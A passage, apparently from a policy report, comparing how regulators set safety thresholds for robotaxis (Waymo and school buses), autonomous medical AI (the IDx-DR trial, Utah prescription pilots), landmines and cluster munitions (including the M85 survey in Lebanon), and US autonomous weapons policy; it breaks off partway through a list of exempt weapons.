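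Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger, which is closer to the legal standard. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, published in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%, a much narrower lead than the software had over the average driver. The test covered only a small number of crashes, and Waymo ran the simulations itself. The Department for Transport acknowledges that an ideal driver of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions", but adds that one operator's results may not hold for others or for Britain.

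### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case, the district said, a pupil was still in the road.

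Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so counts of injury crashes exclude them. They would also barely affect the rate of violations per mile, because a taxi drives a long way between stopped school buses. The relevant rate is the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered. An authority would have to think of school buses in advance to ask for that figure, and seeing a large total mileage would give it little reason to do so.

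Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. When it announced the recall, it cited its record of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, but accepted that its cars should have behaved better around buses. The district said that some of the violations had happened after an earlier software update meant to prevent them. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined.

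Surveys of American bus drivers imply that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, so Waymo's cars may well have been no worse than average. But the standard in UN and British law is a careful and competent driver, not an average one. Such a driver stops every time for a bus with flashing lights and an extended arm, and a driving examiner would fail a candidate who didn't.

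The three forms of the standard would treat the fault differently. The formula in Regulation 157 does not apply to it because the regulation covers motorways and measures collisions. Under the new UN regulation, a maker has to show that its system obeys traffic rules, but an auditor would find the fault only if the safety case or the confirmatory tests included school buses. The first British principle and the word "legally" in section 1 both cover the fault directly, although a minister would still have to decide how many violations make the risk unacceptable. British law has no equivalent rule about school buses, so a company moving from Texas to London would have to remove the school bus behaviour from its software and add others, which is the sort of adjustment the tenth principle is meant for.

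### Judging by the duty of care

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, law professor William Widen and safety engineer Philip Koopman argue that a vehicle isn't acceptable just because it causes less total harm than the human drivers it replaces. Besides crash statistics, they want regulators to consider legal and ethical questions, including who bears the remaining risk. They note that a 2022 British government study of responsible innovation in self-driving vehicles identified many policy issues but offered no framework for deciding whether a particular vehicle is safe enough.

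Widen and Koopman's alternative starts from the ordinary law of negligence. A driver owes other people a duty of care on every trip. Someone who hits a child while passing a stopped bus can't offer forty years of driving without an accident as a defence. Widen and Koopman would hold a computer driver to the same duty. If it drove in a way that would be negligent in a person, the manufacturer would be liable, however safe the fleet was on average. A court could compare the car's conduct with a careful human's, as courts have done with drivers for a century, so the injured person wouldn't have to find the fault in millions of lines of software.

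The usual reply is that this counts the machine's mistakes and ignores the injuries it prevents. A fleet might replace drivers who would have injured 100 people, and injure only ten of those 100, plus five others in odd accidents that no careful person would have caused. Eighty-five fewer people would be hurt. An authority that refused approval because of the five would protect them but leave 90 others to be injured. Negligence law also generally offers no remedy until somebody suffers harm, so the Austin school district would have had no injury to sue over.

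The reply is a strong argument against requiring a perfect record of careful conduct for approval. It is a much weaker argument against making the manufacturer pay for the five injuries, since a company that prevents so many can probably afford to compensate the people it does hurt, and having to pay would give it a reason to find the fault. The example also assumes that the five injuries are unavoidable. Waymo could correct its cars' behaviour around school buses without losing any of its advantage elsewhere, and in such a case a good average does not justify leaving the fault uncorrected.

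*Ten Times Safer*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that "competent and careful" is too low a standard, given that more than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023. It would still judge safety statistically, requiring roughly a tenfold improvement overall, but would also forbid performance worse than a human's in any single operational design domain, so that a firm couldn't use a good average to hide poor performance in a dangerous neighbourhood. The death toll is a weak argument against the standard, because many of those deaths involved drivers who were neither careful nor competent. The second requirement is more useful, but it would have caught the school bus violations only if somebody had treated streets with stopped school buses as a separate domain and counted violations as well as crashes.

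The British draft could allow part of what Widen and Koopman want. The department suggests that ministers could use the same behaviours after a collision to judge whether a vehicle drove as it should have and whether to impose a sanction. An investigator could then find a vehicle at fault for a single instance of careless driving, even if the fleet's annual figures were excellent.

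## Medical AI that diagnoses or prescribes without a doctor

Software that reads photographs of the eye makes a mistake in about one patient in nine, so a trial with a few hundred patients can measure its error rate, whereas a robotaxi fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show how rarely it kills someone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on such a trial in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. In 2026 Utah began letting AI systems renew and issue prescriptions on much less evidence, with physicians checking fewer of the decisions as the number of patients grows.

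### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get the eye exams that doctors recommend. The company IDx therefore designed its software for the primary care clinics that these patients already visit. A staff member photographs each retina twice, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist.

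*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices across the United States. All were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If the software rejected their pictures, they tried again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary.

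A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned its thickness. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing what IDx-DR had reported. Their grades were the reference standard, the answers the trial treated as correct. Because IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff founded the company, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient and did not give IDx the results until the end.

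The analysis covers 819 of the 900 participants. Eight did not complete the procedures, 40 had no expert grade, and the software rejected the photographs of another 33.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5%). The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% come from a statistical model. The model adjusts specificity because, partway through the trial, researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

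Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 200 of them have the disease. This 20% rate is close to the 19% among participants the trial enrolled without that targeting.

| | Software refers | Software clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 174 | 26 | 200 |
| Without the disease | 74 | 726 | 800 |
| Total | 248 | 752 | 1,000 |

About 70% of the patients the software refers have the disease, as do 3.5% of those it clears. These percentages depend on how common the disease is. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same software would refer about 132, and a third of them would be ill.

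A regulator has to set goals for both sensitivity and specificity, because software that referred every patient would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. A missed case is more dangerous than a false alarm, which sends the patient to an eye examination that was probably due anyway.

The software missed 26 of 200 cases, but Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The software also caught all 16 participants with the most advanced form of the disease. The FDA accepted the misses partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and a later screening may catch it. But in a separate study, 24 people each went through the procedure ten times, and the software's results agreed 99.6% of the time. Someone it misses today will probably get the same result next week, so a repeat screening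 helps mainly once the disease has become worse.

### Whether 85% was really the pass mark

The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, gives "performance thresholds" of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded both. For sensitivity, only the point estimate did so. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could well be below 85%. The entire interval for specificity was above the threshold, starting at 88.3%.

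The formal statistical test used lower thresholds. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with a 2.5% risk of error. The 85% and 82.5% figures were the "alternative hypotheses", which reflected the expected number of participants as well as the regulatory requirements. IDx-DR therefore had to show with statistical confidence that its sensitivity was above 75%, but only its best estimate had to exceed 85%.

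The difference matters because a point estimate depends partly on chance. With 198 diseased participants, software with a true sensitivity of 85% would have about an even chance of scoring above 85%, and software with a true sensitivity of 82% would have about one chance in eight. For the lower end of its confidence interval to exceed 85%, IDx-DR would have had to detect 179 of the 198, six more than it did. The trial is good evidence that the software misses fewer than 20% of cases, but doesn't establish that the software misses fewer than 15%.

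The missing expert grades leave a similar doubt. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that all 40 would have contradicted the software, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which would still have passed the formal test but is below 85%.

### A narrow permission and a rule without a number

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. If the software can't produce a result, the clinic must test the patient again or refer them. This precaution matters because 10 of the 33 participants whose photographs the software rejected had retinopathy.

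An eye specialist would also notice other problems. The software did not flag six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. IDx did not design it to detect glaucoma, and the label warns clinics of this, but a patient who hears that the eye test was clear may not realize that it didn't check for glaucoma. As with automatic landing, the performance test covered only one of the several tasks that a professional does.

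When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it wrote a general rule for retinal diagnostic software. Later applicants must measure sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use and report confidence intervals, but the rule sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The FDA works out those minimums in discussions with each applicant, so they can change without a change to the rule.

The goals changed for AEYE-DS, a rival system that the FDA cleared in 2022. According to Innolitics, its lower confidence bounds had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. In a study of 531 people, AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 91.4%. IDx-DR's lower bound for sensitivity was 81.8%, so it would have narrowly missed AEYE-DS's sensitivity goal, even though 82% sounds easier to meet than IDx-DR's 85%.

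### Performance after authorisation

The FDA cleared a third system, EyeArt, in 2020, after a trial with 655 participants. Innolitics gives EyeArt's sensitivity as 92.9% to 100% and its specificity as 85.2% to 92.0%, depending on the group of patients. In a much larger evaluation of 30,405 consecutive episodes in England's national screening programme, EyeArt detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

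IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used its system. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* adds that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual and gives it a reason to watch for errors. Errors are difficult to find, though, because when no clinician reads the images, a missed case goes unnoticed until the patient sees a specialist or loses vision.

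An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, ten percentage points higher than in the trial's ten clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the trial's stricter reference standard and partly to photographs taken by novices. Sensitivity could drop further in clinics with less careful staff than those in the trial.

### Approving updates in advance

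An updated version of the software may perform differently from the one in the trial. IDx gave the FDA a protocol that specifies how large a change would require a new filing. The company filed for version 2.3 under this protocol, and the FDA cleared it in 2022. The company tested this version on data from the original trial, and it scored 87.7% and 90.1% (Innolitics reproduces the figures). Reusing the data avoids the cost of another trial, but the test becomes less independent each time because developers may learn which images earlier versions got wrong.

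Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the applicant describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what new risks might follow. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the applicant can release it without another filing. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

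For example, a company planning to add a second camera could commit to collecting new photographs from 300 patients with the disease and releasing the update only if the lower confidence bound for sensitivity was above 82%. The FDA would approve the test beforehand, and the company would run it and judge the result. The company would have more discretion than with a new filing, but it would still need evidence for each planned change. In California, by contrast, a robotaxi company can update its software without new test miles as long as it doesn't alter the operation that its permit covers.

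### Utah's prescription pilots

U.S. state law ordinarily lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for a company in return for safeguards and data. The office can therefore permit a new use of AI by signing a contract, without new legislation.

Doctronic, a health technology company, launched the first prescription pilot in January 2026. The pilot's contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle, and Doctronic's software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It can renew the prescription for up to 90 days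 or pass the case to a physician, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

The agreement lists more than 160 medicines that the software may renew. Many are as mild as vitamin D, but the list also includes the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, either of which could kill someone if renewed by mistake.

Nolla Health's pilot began in October 2026 and goes further in one respect, because the software issues new prescriptions. It treats only adults with mild to moderate acne. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates an "acne severity score". It then selects from pre-approved topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting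 price of $4.99 a month.

Both pilots loosen supervision in three stages.

| Physician's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

Under the agreement, Doctronic's first stage covers 250 patients in total. If each patient renews one drug, that averages fewer than two patients per drug. Some drugs would probably reach the second stage without a physician having checked a single renewal. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be a much stronger safeguard.

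### What would stop the loosening

Doctronic's agreement names the measures for the first stage: how often the software approves a request, how often a physician agrees with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no threshold for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter of 21 April, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), states that "consistent safety must be demonstrated" before the second stage begins, but it also gives no number. Sunil's account of Nolla's pilot and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) give the patient counts but no error rate that would halt the pilot.

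Like California's 50,000 miles, the patient counts are a process threshold. They set how much experience a company needs before it moves on, and officials decide whether that experience was good. Utah's officials can cancel Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, which would end the company's protection from enforcement. But without a stated limit on bad results, Doctronic can't know what would count as failure, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have been lenient.

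The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been cautious so far. After about three months, its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in every reported disagreement between software and physician as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. But outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, although Doctronic expected to begin automatic renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

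### What 100 or 500 patients can show

A small number of patients is enough to reveal a common fault. If the software made a particular mistake with 2% of patients, it would almost certainly do so at least once among Doctronic's first 250, and a physician could catch it before the prescription went out.

Rare errors are harder to detect. Under the zero-failure bound, 100 patients without a serious error exclude only error rates above 3%, and 500 exclude only rates above 0.6%. Even if Doctronic completed its first two stages without a serious error, the rate could be as high as one in 400. If its software overlooks a dangerous drug interaction once in every 1,000 patients, there is a 22% chance that this happens during the first stage and a 71% chance that it happens by the end of the second. In the third stage, a physician who reviews 5% of renewals would see about one in 20 of these errors.

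These limits are easier to accept for acne creams than for blood thinners, since the wrong cream will usually do no worse than irritate the skin. To rule out more than one dangerous renewal in 1,000, a state would need about 3,000 renewals without an error, more than twice the number in Doctronic's first two stages. Harm may also appear weeks after a renewal, when the physician has already reviewed the decision and found nothing wrong.

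Agreement with physicians is a weaker measure than it seems. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations. If they agree in 96 of the pilot's first 100 cases, the true rate could be from about 90% to 99%. In the first stage, the physician decides whether to approve a prescription the software has already prepared, which makes agreement more likely. By contrast, the experts in the IDx-DR trial did not know the software's answer. Utah could get much better evidence with little extra effort if physicians made their own decision in each case before seeing the software's.

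Independent reviewers would also help. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical advisor is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), does allow outside auditors, vetted by the office, to examine anonymised data. It also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

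### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They objected that software would renew medicines that can have side effects or interact with other drugs, without the necessary clinical oversight. They also said the state had told them about the agreement too late. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news.

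The next day, the Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot. It said that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care, and that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch. It also invited the board, whose role is advisory, to examine the results. This answers the demand for immediate suspension well, but barely addresses the board's main concern, which was the later stages.

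Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a related objection in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". Any threshold that lets a machine act alone will have this effect, so the strength of the objection depends on whether the evidence justifies reducing review. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts AI prescribing in principle but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Doctors must complete years of training and examinations before they can work without someone checking each prescription.

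The best argument for the pilot is that the care it replaces is often cursory or missing. In its proposal, Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. People who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment suffer harm too. In considering whether the software should need access to patients' full health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) similarly looks at what clinicians usually know when they renew a prescription. To turn this argument into a performance threshold, the office would have to measure how often ordinary renewals go wrong and require the software to do at least as well.

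Federal law may still impose a threshold. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The classification greatly affects the evidence a company needs. As a device, IDx-DR needed a trial with 900 participants before it could advise anyone to see an eye specialist, while Doctronic's software can renew a blood thinner under a contract that sets no pass mark.

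## Landmines and cluster munitions: failure rates written into weapons rules

A landmine explodes when somebody steps on it or drives over it, which may be years after the soldier who laid it has left. Some newer submunitions (the small explosives that a shell or bomb scatters over an area) use sensors to detect and attack vehicles, also with no human present. Several governments allow such weapons only if they meet a required failure rate or have a particular technical feature. Officials review the results of Utah's prescription pilots without a pass mark. The weapons rules set pass marks as exact as one in a thousand, but no independent authority checks whether the weapons meet them.

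Most of these rules concern whether a weapon stops being dangerous when it should. Governments leave the question of whether it attacks the right target to officials' approval.

### Mines that must switch themselves off

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, belongs to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them. If an army scatters such mines from aircraft or artillery, they must meet two limits in the protocol's Technical Annex:

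- no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days
- no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days

An army that scatters 10,000 mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 live ones after a month and ten after four months. The second limit depends on self-deactivation, a back-up that disables a mine when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the most the first limit allows, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them. A battery suits this job because a mine that needs power to explode becomes harmless when the battery is flat, even if the flat battery also stopped it from self-destructing.

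Hand-laid mines must meet the same limits unless the army fences, marks and monitors the area, and clears it before leaving. The fence works like an operational design domain, because the army may use a mine that never switches itself off only where it can keep civilians out. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused from these duties, although mines are most likely to be left unguarded then. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no numerical limit and requires a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

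No authority approves a mine before an army uses it. The limits apply to how the maker "designed and constructed" the mine, and the protocol prescribes no test. To show that a mine meets the one-in-a-thousand limit, by the zero-failure bound, a maker would have to leave about 3,000 of them in the ground for 120 days and find none still working. Member countries self-certify, to use the term from vehicle law. They report on the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements and consult one another if problems arise. They could also postpone compliance for existing stocks by up to nine years.

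### The American 1% limit

In June 2008 the US Department of Defense limited the failure rate of cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets and bombs that release submunitions. After 2018, American forces would be allowed to use only those that left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) describes this requirement as "unwaiverable". Until the deadline, a combatant commander, the senior officer for a region, had to approve any use of munitions that did not meet the limit.

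The department withdrew the requirement on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline. It argued that potential enemies had become more capable and that it had spent too little on replacements. Commanders may now use the older weapons in extreme situations, and the policy sets no date for retiring them. New purchases must either meet the 1% limit or have "advanced features to minimize the risks", for which the policy sets no numerical standard. This was still the latest American policy in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026).

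A separate limit applies to exports. In *Statement on Cluster Munitions*, Welch (2026) told the Senate in September that US law still prohibits the sale or transfer of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. President Joe Biden approved transfers to Ukraine in 2023 despite this limit. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid estimated from its own work clearing unexploded weapons that at least 20% of the American M42 and M46 submunitions fail.

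### What a percentage leaves on the ground

A strike with 10,000 submunitions leaves 100 unexploded at a failure rate of 1%, and 1,000 at a rate of 10%. A strike of that size is not unusually large, since one full load of an American rocket launcher holds 7,728. Israel fired roughly four million submunitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 unexploded there.

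A limit on the failure rate doesn't limit the total number of duds. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), Norwegian People's Aid compares two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 submunitions. If both had a 10% failure rate, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles with submunitions would leave 47,500. The submunition duds are also smaller and easier for a child to pick up.

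### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli submunition that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell carrying 49 of them opens several hundred metres above the ground, and the shell's spin scatters them and helps to arm them. Each should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a burning delay should set it off a few seconds later. Because of this self-destruct device, many governments regarded the M85 as the most reliable submunition available, and several cited tests with failure rates below 1%.

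British forces fired 102,802 M85 submunitions in Iraq in 2003. Their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert there usually saw two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four. At that rate there would have been 4,000 to 8,000 duds, but nobody counted them systematically.

The question became urgent in 2007, when governments began negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions. Britain proposed banning only those without a self-destruct device or similar safeguard, and others wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports the failure rate that a former British bomb disposal officer, a Norwegian defence scientist and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid measured on the ground in Lebanon. Norway's foreign ministry funded the work.

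Israel had not disclosed how many shells it fired or where they landed, so the team reconstructed both from the debris. The team studied six sites in detail, and at four of them deminers searched the whole area by eye and then with detectors to a depth of 20 cm. They counted the duds, including those that the Lebanese army had already removed from known positions. To count the shells, they looked for empty casings, impact craters and the base parts that fall off when a shell opens. They could draw firm conclusions at three of the four fully searched sites.

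| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together the three sites had 42 duds out of 392 submunitions, or nearly 11%. The sample is biased, because deminers only knew of places where somebody had found a dud, but that bias can't plausibly make a 1% failure rate look like 11%. If each M85 independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of three shells leaving 17 or more duds would be less than one in a trillion.

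The bias makes 11% a poor estimate of the average failure rate for all the M85s that Israel fired. King and colleagues say they did not set out to measure that average. Another clearance organisation estimated 1.5–3% at a different site after a brief inspection, and Inter Press Service reported that independent studies had put the rate at 5 to 10%.

In another respect, the survey understates the danger. King and colleagues left out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low, because little can be learned from them about the M85 itself. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells left another 43 duds, bringing the total to 49. Including them would raise the failure rate for the whole site to 25%. All 49 duds are a danger to a farmer who wants to use the land.

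### Why the test range gave a better result

Norway tested 9,408 of its own M85s in 2006, on a flat range covered in sand and gravel, with sensors that recorded every explosion. Of these, 104 (1.11%) were duds. Earlier tests there had found dud rates of 2.04% for Norwegian stock and 2.3% for British stock, so the claim of a rate below 1% was already doubtful before anyone surveyed Lebanon.

Tests on ranges leave out many of the conditions that make submunitions fail. Mud, snow and vegetation cushion the impact, branches catch the ribbons that help to arm the fuze, poor storage corrodes parts, and tired gunners set shells incorrectly. Lebanon had few of these problems. The ground was mostly hard and stony, the army had stored its shells properly, and its professional gunners were under little fire. King and colleagues therefore expect even higher failure rates elsewhere.

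The force of the gun is a more likely cause. In the Norwegian tests, 0.92% of the M85s failed when the gunners used a medium charge and 1.47% when they used the largest their guns could take. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which can bend or jam parts of the fuze as the submunitions leave the shell. Some countries, including Israel, have longer guns that can take an even larger charge, though nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charges it used in Lebanon.

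Norway's hard ground also hid a weakness in the self-destruct device, the feature that was supposed to make the weapon acceptable. In a test of almost 10,000 submunitions, nearly every M85 that armed itself exploded on impact, so the self-destruct device was needed in only 35. It failed in nine of those, or about one in four, though the sample is very small. Without the device, the overall failure rate would have risen only from 1.11% to 1.38%.

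In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had armed themselves, compared with nine of the 104 duds in Norway. Armed duds made up roughly 5% of all M85s fired in Lebanon, about fifty times the rate in Norway, while unarmed duds were only about five times as common. A larger propellant charge makes shells spin faster, but the resulting damage mostly prevents arming, so it doesn't explain the armed duds. King and colleagues suspect faulty explosive components. They doubt that age mattered much, because the M85s used in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were only six or seven years older than Norway's. Part of the gap remains unexplained, which makes it hard to correct test results with a simple safety margin.

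### Counting only the armed duds

Before the survey appeared, Israel Military Industries, the maker of the M85, gave the submunition's "hazardous dud rate" as 0.06%, counting only duds that had armed themselves. In a letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, it compared this figure with United Nations estimates of 20–40% for American submunitions, which appear to include all duds. Germany proposed a protocol that would have banned submunitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more. If one dud in ten is armed, as in Norway, a weapon could meet that limit with a total failure rate of nearly 10%.

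Norwegian scientists put 93 unarmed M85s in cement mixers for up to half an hour each to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded. They had expected unarmed duds to be safe to disturb.

The American export law is similarly ambiguous. It limits unexploded submunitions to 1% "after arming", which could mean that unarmed duds don't count. On that reading, the M85's result in Norway would be about 0.1% instead of 1.11%. But the law also requires the rate to hold "across the range of intended operational environments", which, if enforced, is much harder than meeting it on a gravel field.

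Governments responded to the bad test results in different ways. Britain's defence ministry averaged its 2.3% failure rate with the 0.74% rate from older acceptance tests and reported a combined rate of 1.9%. Switzerland claimed that technical changes made its version of the M85 different, though King and colleagues reply that these changes would not affect most causes of failure. Norway, which had set a 1% limit on failures, extended its suspension of the weapon.

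### A treaty with no failure rate

The governments that adopted the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) in Dublin included no maximum failure rate. They banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, but excluded from the definition any munition with all five of these characteristics:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
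3. Each can detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 fails at least the first four. Norwegian People's Aid says its report informed the negotiations, and the result matches the report's argument that nobody could reliably check a failure rate. Britain, which had wanted to keep the M85, signed the convention. The survey was probably not the only reason, since a lower failure rate would not protect civilians from submunitions that explode during the attack.

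In Coglianese's terms, the negotiators replaced a performance standard with a design standard. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any, and a maker can't improve the result by choosing a test range that favors its weapon. But the convention bans a small submunition no matter how reliable it becomes, and permits a munition with all five features no matter how often those features fail. Testing the permitted kind thoroughly would be difficult anyway, because each one is expensive and armies own relatively few.

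A performance claim can also make soldiers less careful. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85, which left duds in neighbourhoods of Basra.

### Leaving the treaties

Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention when its withdrawal took effect in March 2025. It cited "significant advancements" in the technology, including better self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid responded by republishing the M85 survey, and maintains that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the survey's conclusions. The convention still has 112 full members, and none is confirmed to have used the weapon since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Cluster munitions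 killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The limits of 10% and one in a thousand matter in practice again for a country that leaves the ban but remains in Amended Protocol II. The United States never joined the ban, and in December 2025 it loosened its own restrictions on these mines, as Human Rights Watch's *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) notes.

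The United States is also buying a new cluster munition, the XM1208 artillery shell, from an Israeli state-owned company. The shell releases nine submunitions, one fewer than the convention's cut-off of ten. It would still almost certainly fail the requirement that each submunition weigh more than 4 kg, because nine that heavy would leave very little of a typical 43 kg shell for the casing and other parts. In March 2026, five members of Congress asked the Defense Department for the XM1208's failure rate and the test conditions used to measure it (Jacobs and Houlahan, 2026).

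## Autonomous weapons: approval by officials without a numerical standard

The United States has published no numerical limit on how often a weapon that selects its own targets may select the wrong one, although governments do set numerical limits on how many scattered mines may stay live. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use, unless it is exempt. The officials decide for themselves whether the weapon performs well enough.

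The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy doesn't prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone sent to destroy a particular column of enemy tanks visible on the operator's screen is semi-autonomous, but an identical drone sent to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank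 is not a specific group.

Four groups of weapons can skip the senior reviews and go through only the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fire only at objects
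- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

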